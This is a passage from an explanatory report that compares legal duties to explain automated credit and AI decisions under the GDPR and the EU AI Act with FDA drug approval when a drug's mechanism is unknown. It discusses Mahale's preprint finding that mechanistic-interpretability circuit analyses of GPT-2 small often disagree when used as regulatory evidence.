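The authority also stopped KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. It did so because the agency had no contract with him, no consent and no authorising law, and therefore met none of the exceptions in Article 22, not because the scoring was opaque. The energy supplier did meet an exception, because it received at least 6,000 applications a month and checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would have taken about 18 full-time employees. It still had to explain its decision, even though the decision was lawful. Under the GDPR, then, failing to explain a decision leads to an order and possibly a fine, but processing can be stopped altogether if it has no legal basis.

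A German court in Wiesbaden reached a similar result for SCHUFA on 19 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, or on 19 December, according to IHK Saarland. The claimant had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and the bank refused after SCHUFA gave a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. According to PPC Land, the court required SCHUFA to identify the data behind the score, explain why they predict repayment, rank them by influence and show how changes would alter the result. SCHUFA could keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court allowed an appeal.

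Some courts have read the duty more narrowly. A Munich regional court ruled in April 2025 that an agency need not explain its logic if no Article 22 decision exists, and can withhold its algorithm as a trade secret (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). In June 2026 Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that general economic statistics used in a score are not the scored person's data, but left open whether Article 15(1)(h) might require their disclosure anyway (PPC Land, *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so the standard may change.

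### A circuit diagram under the CJEU's standard

Suppose a European lender refuses an applicant because its network rejected her for having both missed payments and high card balances. The network would have accepted her with only one of them. To explain the refusal, the lender sends her a diagram of the circuit behind it, and the circuit has passed every test.

A lender that gave a refused applicant a circuit diagram would not satisfy the right to an explanation. She would find the diagram as hard to understand as a formula, which the CJEU rejected, and a complete diagram would be the kind of step-by-step account the court also rejected. The court objected because such material is hard to follow, so a more faithful circuit would not help. As with a US refusal letter, someone would also have to translate the circuit's units into facts about her.

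The phrase "actually applied" seems more favourable to circuits. On a strict reading, the lender would have to describe what the network really computed, which is close to what researchers mean by faithfulness. But the CJEU ties the phrase to the requirement that the person be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The lender could comply by telling her that it used her payment record and card balances, that the model treats the two problems together as much worse than either alone, and that it would have accepted her if either one were fixed. A circuit would support this statement, but the lender could also work it out by running the network on the four combinations of each problem being present or fixed.

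A circuit could be more useful to an authority checking whether an explanation is true. CK could not tell whether Dun & Bradstreet had weighted her data equally. If a company gives its model to the authority under the trade secrets procedure, an expert could use circuit analysis to look for a calculation that the explanation omits. Rerunning the model with CK's data would have been simpler, though, and would probably have exposed the contradiction in her case.

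### Whether a lawful counterfactual can mislead

A counterfactual explanation describes how the outcome would have changed if a person's data had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without examining the model's internals. It requires only the ability to rerun the model. It is also precise enough for an authority to test, unlike a vague remark about equal weighting.

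A single refusal usually has many true counterfactuals. Suppose a network puts an applicant's chance of default at 8.4%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. With €2,000 more income a year, her estimate would have been 7.9%. With a different postcode and the same income, it would have been 4.9%. The lender could truthfully tell her about the income and leave out the postcode, which would have lowered the estimate far more. She might then try to earn more and never object to the lender judging her by her neighbourhood.

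The better reading is that the income counterfactual alone would not satisfy the law. Read in isolation, the CJEU's suggestion seems to allow the Vienna court to accept a counterfactual as sufficient, but the CJEU offered it as one way of being transparent and intelligible, shortly after requiring companies to describe the procedure actually applied and make clear which data they used. The main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision, and an applicant who does not know about the postcode cannot contest its use. The Datenschutzbehörde's order and the Wiesbaden ruling support this reading, since both required the agency to explain the influence of the data as well.

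Even a fuller explanation can give a false picture of the computation. The hypothetical bank's default model wrongly rated borrowers as safer once their card balances passed 80% of the limit. Suppose the bank refuses a man whose balance is at 80% and tells him that his balance mattered most, that the model treated it as a sign of financial strain, and that the bank would have accepted him at 40%. Every statement is true, and the explanation would probably satisfy the authorities. But he would reasonably conclude that a lower balance always helps, when the bank would also have accepted him with his card at its limit.

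Technically, the bank has not lied about the mechanism, because a counterfactual describes only inputs and outputs, and two networks can compute differently yet have all the same counterfactuals. Leaving out the mechanism does little harm to the refused man, who can still contest the decision and knows a change that would have reversed it. The bank's own validator, not the customer, needs to find the flaw. The GDPR therefore allows an explanation that gives customers what they need but leaves them with a wrong picture of the model, which seems reasonable for a right meant to help them challenge decisions.

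### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Article 86, as described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

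The person affected by the decision requests the explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not its developer. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. In a case like CK's, it could be disputed who the deployer is, because the phone operator made the decision but the scoring company ran the system.

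Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a loan officer or adviser relies on a score but makes the final choice. A bank might have to explain to an applicant that the system rated her as high risk, that an officer could have overruled it and did not, and that the bank refused her because of her debts, none of which requires an account of the model's logic. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which compares Article 86 with the GDPR and the EU's consumer credit directive, describes the GDPR's wording as more technical and seemingly more limited. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it would add little when the GDPR covers a fully automated refusal. Separate documentation duties require the developer to give the deployer information about the system.

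It is uncertain when the right in Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. A deployer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying them are in the chapter whose duties were postponed. Until December 2027, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

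## EU documentation for high-risk systems, and a test of circuits as evidence

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a refused applicant ask a deployer how an AI system contributed to the decision. A deployer that bought the system can explain little beyond what the seller has told it. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must write technical documentation before it may sell a high-risk system. This file must demonstrate to the authorities that the system meets the Act's requirements. The file is therefore a condition of deployment, whereas US credit law and the GDPR penalise a company for poor explanations after it has made the decisions.

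High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, marking students' work and assessing asylum applications. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of one of these products is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

### What the provider must write down

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the file, which the July 2026 amendments did not change. Most of the required items match kinds of understanding that other legal regimes already require.

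| Part of Annex IV | What the provider must describe | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | The general logic; the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions; what the system optimises for; any trade-offs | Design rationale |
| 2(d) | Where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Design rationale |
| 2(g) | Tests, test data and accuracy metrics, with signed and dated reports | Validated performance |
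| 3 | Limits of performance, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Known limitations |
| 2(e) and 3 | Measures that help deployers interpret the outputs | Closest to reasons for a decision |

The validator of the hypothetical loan-default model would recognise nearly all of this. Her notes on the missing applicants and the paused loans would go under data and limitations, and her table comparing expected and actual defaults would go under tests.

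Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of Articles 13 to 15, which add requirements for the system itself. Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

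Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025) identifies open questions about how to apply the transparency and accuracy provisions.

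### "General logic" without a method

Point 2(b) of Annex IV asks for "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", which seems to be the phrase most favourable to mechanistic interpretability. For a scorecard, the provider could print the points table. For a neural network, the phrase could mean what the developers set up, for example, that the network takes 40 facts about a borrower, estimates the chance of default, and was trained to minimise its errors on past loans. It could also mean what the network learned to compute.

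The first reading fits the text better. Annex IV includes the general logic in the system's "design specifications", alongside the developers' choices and their reasons, but nobody designed the circuits in a trained network. The word "general" also suggests a summary, and the whole list is required only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

Two arguments support the more demanding reading. The first is that point 2(b) also requires "the relevance of the different parameters", and engineers call a network's weights its parameters, as the Act itself does in Annex VII, on access to trained models. But a provider could not sensibly describe the relevance of millions of individual weights, so in point 2(b) the word more plausibly means the factors that the system takes into account. The second is that Recital 72 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that deployers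 should be able to understand how the system works. However, recitals are not binding, and a deployer's staff would get no more from a circuit diagram than a refused applicant would.

Neither reading prescribes a technique. Article 14 comes closest, since overseers must be able to interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", but it doesn't name any tools or methods. A provider may therefore file a circuit, a ranking of inputs, or a plain description with test results.

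Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to match the Act's explanation duties to existing tools. They considered only methods that work on any kind of model by changing its inputs and observing its outputs. They scored ten of these on properties such as faithfulness and stability, starting with ChatGPT's estimates and revising every one. SHAP, a feature-attribution tool, did best on avoiding false positives and false negatives. Five of the ten got the lowest possible score for stability, meaning that a small change to the input can produce a quite different explanation. The researchers caution that the scores do not prove legal compliance and are only meaningful for comparing these ten tools.

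### Who checks the file, and from when

For most uses in Annex III, including credit and recruitment, nobody outside the company has to approve the file before the sale. The provider compares its own documentation with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies. Biometric systems may need an assessment by a notified body, which is an independent assessor, for example if no official technical standards exist yet. Systems in Annex I products go through the assessment that the product law prescribes.

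Even a notified body starts with documents and tests. It may ask the provider for more evidence or run tests itself. According to Osborne Clarke's text, it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted "all other reasonable means" of checking. An assessor would need this access to repeat a circuit analysis.

A company can also become a provider by putting someone else's AI to a high-risk use, for example by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The original provider must then share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. None of this concerns the model's mechanism, although a frontier model is most likely to end up in a high-risk system this way.

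The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026 and those for Annex I products in August 2027, but the amendments postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties partly to late technical standards and to member states slow to set up their supervisory bodies. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because of the postponement, no provider has yet had to file an Annex IV document, and no authority has had to decide whether a circuit belongs in one.

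### Mahale's experiment

Ajay Pravin Mahale tested how well a circuit would do this job in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint published in August 2026. Mahale asked how often a provider's statement based on a circuit would match the statement of a second competent analyst who studied the same system with the same software but made different, defensible choices.

The test used GPT-2 small and the well-known name task, in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. The software treats the network as 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, and a circuit is a subset of those connections. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation.

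| Choice | Options | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | How the software rates the importance of each connection |
| Ablation method | 7 | How to disable a connection |
| Corruption | 4 | Which altered sentences to compare with the originals |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to score a circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | How good a score is enough, which settles the circuit's size |
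| Prompt variant | 2 | Which form of the test sentences to use |
| Seed | 5 | Which sentences the program happens to sample |

Five of the seven ablation methods use altered sentences, which can be corrupted in four ways, so ablation and corruption combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. Multiplying by the number of combinations of the other options gives 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. Each represents the choices a particular analyst might make.

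Mahale pre-registered the study, committing to the analysis plan and pass marks before the main run so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the library, since it was the instrument under test, so the total fell to 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, which left 7,561.

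To compare the results as legal evidence, Mahale used fixed code to turn each circuit into a statement for the file, because a language model would have added variation of its own. The main version, for the person overseeing the system, records whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few components, a moderate number or many. That allows nine statements. A separate version, for the person affected by a decision, begins with the part of the input that mattered most.

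### How often the analysts disagreed

Two specifications chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. Before the run, Mahale had set 20% as the level above which the statements would count as unstable. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in the early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mostly in the late layers. An authority that received two files, one with each statement, would have contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

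The circuits behind the statements differed even more, with a typical pair sharing only 4% of their combined connections. The average overlap was still about 45 times what chance would produce, but chance overlap is tiny when each circuit's 200 connections are chosen from more than 32,000.

A standards body could try to reduce the disagreement by requiring everyone to use the same settings. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if the body standardized one setting at a time.

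| What the analysts agree on | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |

The combination of ablation and corruption accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the evaluation metric for only 0.7%, but the metric has the largest effect on the statements. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise the ablation method and leave the disagreement between the statements almost unchanged.

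Circuit size explains much of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. This is the lowest figure in the study and the fairest to circuits, but it averages over very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, presumably because a circuit that large touches almost every component. Among smaller circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to read, Mahale's breakdown by size implies that about 45% of same-size pairs disagree when the statement includes the size class.

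### The disagreement formula

The disagreement rate is the chance that two analysts, picked at random, file different statements. If *N* analysts file statements, and *n* of them file a particular one, then

*F* = 1 − [sum of *n* × (*n* − 1) over all the statements] ÷ [*N* × (*N* − 1)]

Suppose ten analysts study one system. Four conclude that the behaviour comes from the early layers, three from the middle layers and three from the late layers. The ten analysts form 45 pairs. Six pairs within the group of four agree, as do three pairs within each group of three, for a total of 12. The other 33 pairs disagree, which is 73%, almost exactly the rate in Mahale's experiment.

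The rate cannot reach 100% when there are many more analysts than possible statements, because some analysts must make the same statement. With nine possible statements and thousands of specifications, the rate can be at most about 89%.

### A threshold for accepting the evidence

*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a test that an authority could apply to any statement based on a circuit. The provider would list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the rule that turns circuits into statements. It would then run every combination of these choices and report the share that produced the most common statement. The authority would accept the statement only if that share reached a minimum, which Mahale sets at 95%, 90% or 80% depending on how much disagreement the authority will tolerate.

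In the example of ten analysts, the most common statement has a 40% share, but eight analysts would have to agree to meet even the loosest minimum. The real share of 41.1% also falls short. The crudest statement that Mahale tried, for the affected person, has only two possible versions, and the more common one still falls short with a share of 72.9%.

The test's main attraction is that an authority applying it would not have to decide which analytic choices are correct. But the provider lists the defensible choices, so it could omit those that would reduce agreement, and the authority would need its own experts to notice. The loosest minimum also allows a lot of disagreement. If eight of ten analysts file one statement and two file another, the majority's statement passes, although 36% of pairs of analysts disagree.

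For the same reason, a statement limited to layers might still pass this test, despite the 27.1% figure, if everyone studied circuits of the same size. If 84 of 100 analysts filed one statement and 16 filed another, 27% of pairs would disagree, but the majority's statement would meet the 80% minimum.

Agreement among analysts also doesn't show that a circuit is accurate. If the authority prescribed every setting, every analyst would get the same circuit, but they could all be wrong about the model in the same way, like two bank models trained on the same flawed records.

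### The limits of the experiment

The study is a single-author preprint that tested one small model on one task. Mahale says the results don't support conclusions about larger models, which have more layers and components that could increase or decrease the disagreement. Mahale has pre-registered a repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint appeared. The software also lacks some defensible methods, so the experiment did not cover the full range of reasonable choices.

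The threshold removed only 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used the comprehensiveness metric, but 3,083 of those that used sufficiency. As a result, more than half of the 7,561 remaining specifications used comprehensiveness, compared with a quarter in the original design. The 73.2% therefore underrepresents analysts who never use comprehensiveness.

At equal size, 27% of pairs of real circuits disagreed, compared with 42% of pairs of random circuits, which are random selections of connections. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits agreed slightly more often than real ones, because a large random circuit always produces the same statement. Mahale treats this as a side effect of size, not a finding. So the software finds something in the network, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

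The rule for writing statements is the easiest part to criticize, as Mahale admits. The disagreement rate stayed between 70% and 77% under different boundaries between size classes, and was still 57% when size was left out of the statement, so the boundaries did not create the result. A more basic objection is that the rule records where a circuit is and how big it is, but not what it does. A provider asked for the general logic would more naturally write that the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. Wang and colleagues found relevant heads in both early and late parts of the network, so two analysts who say "early" and "late" might be describing different parts of the same process.

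Mahale did not test whether analysts would agree on a description of that kind. They might well agree more often, but the authority would then have to ask what the circuit contributed, since anyone could guess the rule about the repeated name by trying out sentences. The circuit adds the claim that particular components carry out the rule, and Mahale's analysts disagreed about claims of that sort.

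### Whether different circuits do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues found in a 2026 study that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* treats that study as the strongest objection to its design. If the finding holds, two analysts who file different circuits may be giving equally good descriptions of the same computation, and the disagreement rate would measure only which circuit each of them happened to pick.

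Mahale measured how often circuits agree. If two circuits do the same job, they should get the same sentences right and the same sentences wrong. Pairs of circuits gave matching verdicts on 60% of sentences, but chance explains nearly all of that agreement. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time will both be right on 49% of sentences and both wrong on 9%, so they will match on 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the level chance predicts and 1 is perfect agreement.

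The reply shows that the circuits in this study are not interchangeable, so Mahale's analysts were not simply choosing among equivalent routes. But the smallest circuits picked the right one of two names only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Two circuits that cannot do the task will naturally fail on different sentences, so part of the low kappa may mean that many settings produce poor circuits, not that good circuits work in different ways. An authority could refuse any circuit that performs badly, but this would probably not remove the disagreement, because more than half of the pairs of circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections still gave different statements.

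Mahale also expected the statements to differ more than the circuits' behaviour did. Overall they did, by 33 percentage points, but when circuits of equal size were compared, the gap was clear only for those with 500 to 2,000 connections. Among the very smallest and largest circuits, behaviour differed more than the statements.

### When more than one explanation is correct

The analysts in Mahale's experiment disagree partly because of their settings, but there may be a deeper reason. According to *Explanation Multiplicity*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard concluded in 2025 that a behaviour need not have a single explanation under the field's own criteria. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes the problem as several distinct circuits, or several abstract descriptions, matching the same behaviour equally well.

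Suppose, for example, that a fraud detector flags a payment when exactly one of two warning signs is present. It could check for at least one sign and then rule out payments with both. Or it could check for the first sign without the second, check for the second without the first, and flag the payment if either check succeeds. The two procedures give the same answer for every payment, so an analyst who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. Experiments on the network's components narrow the possibilities, but several explanations may still fit a large network with redundant parts, such as the Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

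If two explanations both pass every test, a second analyst who files a different circuit has made no mistake, and Annex IV's request for "the" general logic has no single correct answer at this level of detail. For a regulator, this is a different problem from careless analysis, which a standards body can fix by writing better instructions.

The law can allow more than one answer. The US commentary on refusal letters, for example, allows two comparisons that can rank the principal reasons differently. It can allow both because it names them and because both lead to factors that the lender actually scored. EU rules do not name any acceptable ways of finding a circuit, and Mahale's analysts mostly picked different parts, rather than ranking the same parts differently.

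Two different explanations can also be compatible. A provider might file a coarse description of the procedure, such as "finds the repeated name", and list the circuits consistent with it. An authority could then check whether the description holds for every listed circuit. Nobody appears to have tried this for a regulatory file.

### Shared guidelines for auditing circuits

Financial auditors and drug reviewers work from agreed procedures, and researchers who study circuits do not yet have any. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 position paper by Michael Lan and colleagues, proposes a way to develop them. It has three parts:

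- a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and keep revising them
- guidelines that experts distil from whatever proves useful on the platform
- a system that traces each claim back to the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims behind it

Lan and colleagues already list some checks an auditor could make. She could run the method on a random model, where it should find nothing, and see whether it still produces plausible explanations. She could test the explanation on new kinds of input and on a random sample of cases instead of ones the researchers chose. If a study relies on altered sentences, she could try several kinds of alteration, because that choice can change which components seem important. If it relies on a feature, such as one for missed payments, she could check how often the feature fails to activate when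 it should.

Other fields have done something similar. Biologists agreed on the minimum information that researchers must publish about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Medical researchers use the GRADE framework to rate the certainty of clinical evidence. Lan and colleagues don't intend their guidelines as definitive checklists, since a study could pass every item and still be wrong. They also think nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until it has been tested in practice.

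These checks would have caught some bad evidence, such as an explanation that its developers tested on a handful of chosen sentences. They would probably not have settled the disagreements Mahale found. Every setting in that experiment came from published work, so an auditor checking a single study would have found little to object to. The disagreements show up only when someone runs the alternative settings. Mahale's test adds that comparison, which a list of good practices lacks, and *Explanation Multiplicity* offers the test as an answer to Lan and colleagues' call for standards.

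The EU could add such a test later without passing a new law. Article 11 empowers the Commission to amend Annex IV when technical progress makes that necessary for assessing compliance. Standards bodies could also describe an acceptable method in the technical standards they are still preparing, and a provider that followed an officially recognised standard would be presumed to comply. Whoever drafted the text would have to specify how detailed the explanation must be, which settings are permitted and the minimum agreement required. On present evidence, a provider with a small network could meet sensible requirements only with an explanation so general that it would hardly need a circuit.

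## Medicines: approval when the mechanism is unknown

US drug law, like the EU's AI Act, requires a company to assemble evidence before it can sell its product. A drug company must then satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with that evidence, whereas the provider of an AI system for credit or recruitment usually checks its own. The FDA closely examines whether a drug works and how much harm it does, but it can approve a drug when nobody knows how it works.

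### Substantial evidence

The 1938 drug law was about safety. In 1962 Congress added a requirement that drugs be effective and let the FDA withdraw drugs already on sale if they lacked "substantial evidence" that they worked, as the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) recounts.

FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the current definition of substantial evidence. It comes from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, that would let qualified experts conclude that the drug has its claimed effect under the conditions of use in its label. Such a trial needs a comparison group, a sound way of assigning patients to groups, steps to limit bias, a reliable way of measuring how patients respond, and a suitable analysis. These requirements are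 meant to separate the drug's effect from the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

Random assignment is the main reason a trial can show that a drug works without showing how. If chance decides who gets the drug, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck comes from the drug. Like ablating part of a neural network, a trial is an experiment that gives causal evidence, but the researchers intervene on the whole patient and do not learn the steps between the drug and its effect.

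The drug must also be safe for the use on its label. Since every drug has adverse effects, FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for that use. The grounds for refusal in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) include tests that fail to show safety, too little information to judge it, and a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness, but not ignorance of the mechanism.

Not knowing the mechanism does raise the standard of proof, though. FDA has generally wanted at least two convincing trials, according to AGG's *A Guide to FDA’s Evolving Interpretation*, and the 2026 draft explains when one trial plus confirmatory evidence is enough. FDA warns in the draft that a single trial judged by the usual statistical test may mislead if the drug was unlikely to work in the first place, for example because scientists have a poor understanding of the disease and the drug's mechanism.

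Suppose companies test 2,000 drugs. The usual test passes 2.5% of useless drugs, and the trials are large enough to detect 90% of the drugs that work.

| Drugs that really work | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 25 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 180 | 45 | 20% |

In the second row, a second independent trial would cut the number of useless drugs that pass from 45 to about one, but would also reject 18 more of the working drugs. A company that cannot explain how its drug works can therefore compensate with stronger results.

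### What the label must admit

FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes a label as a compilation of information that FDA approves after analysing the company's application. Section 201.57 of the regulations sets out the label's contents. If "the pharmacological mode of action of the drug is unknown", the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) requires the label to state that the information is lacking.

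FDA rewrote section 201.57 in 2006. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives mechanism of action its own heading, 12.1. Companies must still say so when a mechanism is unknown, and the old wording still applies to older drugs. A company may not leave the heading blank or present a guess as established.

Companies must give a scientific rationale for the drug in the application summary, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. This is drug law's closest equivalent to design rationale, though it can be a reasonable hypothesis that later proves wrong.

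### Tecfidera

In March 2013, the FDA approved Biogen Idec's Tecfidera, a capsule of dimethyl fumarate, as a treatment for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord. The 2013 label, which GlobalRPH reproduces, says that the mechanism by which the drug treats the disease "is unknown". It adds that the drug activates the Nrf2 pathway, which is part of how cells respond to a kind of chemical damage.

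The patient charity MSAA says Tecfidera works by activating this pathway. The label's wording is more careful, because evidence that the drug activates the pathway does not show that this activation prevents relapses. Anthropic's researchers had the same problem when their model recommended chocolate soup, as the bias features were active but contributed little to the recommendation.

FDA's *Recommendation for action on NDA 204063* (2013) records that the application relied on two randomised controlled trials. According to MSAA, the drug cut the yearly relapse rate by 53% and slowed the progression of disability by 38% compared with a placebo. In brain scans reported on the label of a generic version, on NDCList, 93% of patients taking the drug had no lesions of the kind that marks active inflammation, against 62% on placebo. Over two years, patients taking the drug developed an average of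 1.5 new lesions of another type, against 5.6 on placebo.

FDA's approval letter, *NDA Approval*, covers two capsule strengths for one use, relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis. It also required Biogen to follow at least 5,000 patients for at least five years, looking for serious infections, cancers and other harms. Biogen also had to test in the laboratory which receptors the drug binds to, so that FDA could judge whether people might abuse it. So FDA did ask for facts about mechanism, but only after approval and to answer a question about safety.

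The trials had shown that Tecfidera could lower the number of lymphocytes, white blood cells that help fight infection. Very low counts occurred in 6% of patients taking it and under 1% of those on placebo, according to a later US label that DocIndia reproduces. Yet 2% of patients in each group had serious infections.

In November 2014, the FDA announced that a 54-year-old woman taking Tecfidera had died after developing PML, a rare brain infection caused by a virus that is harmless in most people (FDA, 2014). She had joined a trial, received a placebo for two years and then taken the drug for about four and a half. Her lymphocyte count had been very low for three and a half of those years. A two-year placebo-controlled trial cannot reveal a harm that takes longer to appear. By then about 4,000 people had taken Tecfidera in trials, only 1,000 of them for four years or more, while over 100,000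 patients had used it since approval.

When FDA approved Tecfidera, it already knew of four PML cases in patients taking other products with the same ingredient, two of whom had had low lymphocyte counts for a long time. These cases were a clue to how the drug might cause harm, even though nobody could explain how it helped. FDA still said it was unknown whether the low count had contributed to the woman's infection. The *TECFIDERA (dimethyl fumarate) delayed-release capsules, for oral use* label of December 2014 added a warning about PML and revised the existing one about low lymphocyte counts. The drug is still on sale, and its current label, in NDCList's *Tecfidera Capsule*, also warns of other serious infections. Guideline Central's *Tecfidera (dimethyl fumarate) kit* dates a warning about serious gut reactions to December 2023.

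### What stands in for a mechanism

Someone who knew exactly how Tecfidera works could predict whether it would help, in whom, at what dose and with what side effects. Drug law addresses these questions separately. A randomised trial shows that the drug helps, and the label limits the claim to the use and dose that the company tested. The rules on CustomsMobile also require the drug in the trial to be standardised in identity, strength, quality, purity and form, because otherwise the trial would be weak evidence about capsules made later.

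Monitoring after sale catches harms that were too rare or too slow to appear in the trials, and the FDA can order changes or stop sales. Tysabri, another drug for multiple sclerosis, temporarily left the market in 2005 because of the same brain infection, according to PMLive's *FDA adds rare brain infection link to Tecfidera labelling*. Relying on this monitoring works only if the early harms are few enough to tolerate while regulators learn from them.

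### Where mechanism still counts

A drug's mechanism matters most when regulators apply trial results to patients or uses the trial didn't test. The FDA will sometimes approve a drug for children based on trials in adults, if there is evidence that the disease, the drug's action and the response are similar in both groups. For Tecfidera, it required a separate trial in patients aged 10 to 17. The FDA may also count success in one disease as support for a closely related use, depending partly on whether the drug acts in the same way in both.

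Scientists also need to predict interactions between drugs, because no one can run a trial of every combination. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs. If scientists know that one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another, they can predict that the second will build up in the blood. For this they need to know how the body processes each drug, but not necessarily how either one treats disease.

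For rare and serious diseases, the 2026 draft allows mechanistic evidence to support a single trial. The disease must be well understood, and the drug must clearly act on its main cause. FDA's example is a disease caused by a single defective gene or enzyme, where the drug corrects the defect or its consequences.

FDA requires some understanding of the mechanism in one situation. Nobody can ethically expose volunteers to a nerve agent to test an antidote, so the "Animal Rule" allows approval based on animal studies. The proposed rule required a reasonably well-understood mechanism, both for the harm the substance causes and for the way the product prevents it. The final rule kept a mechanism condition.

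### London's argument

People who oppose making AI explainable often point to medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation. If medicine tolerates treatments it cannot explain, London argues, it should not reject an accurate diagnostic program for being opaque.

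London also thinks explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though companies usually have a theory of why they should work. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" where causal knowledge is this poor, since a less accurate test misses illnesses.

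The hardest case for London is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model whose workings they could see and correct. London replies that the prediction was right for patients under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs intensive care. On his view, developers should test a system on the decision it will inform, and hospitals should use it only for that decision.

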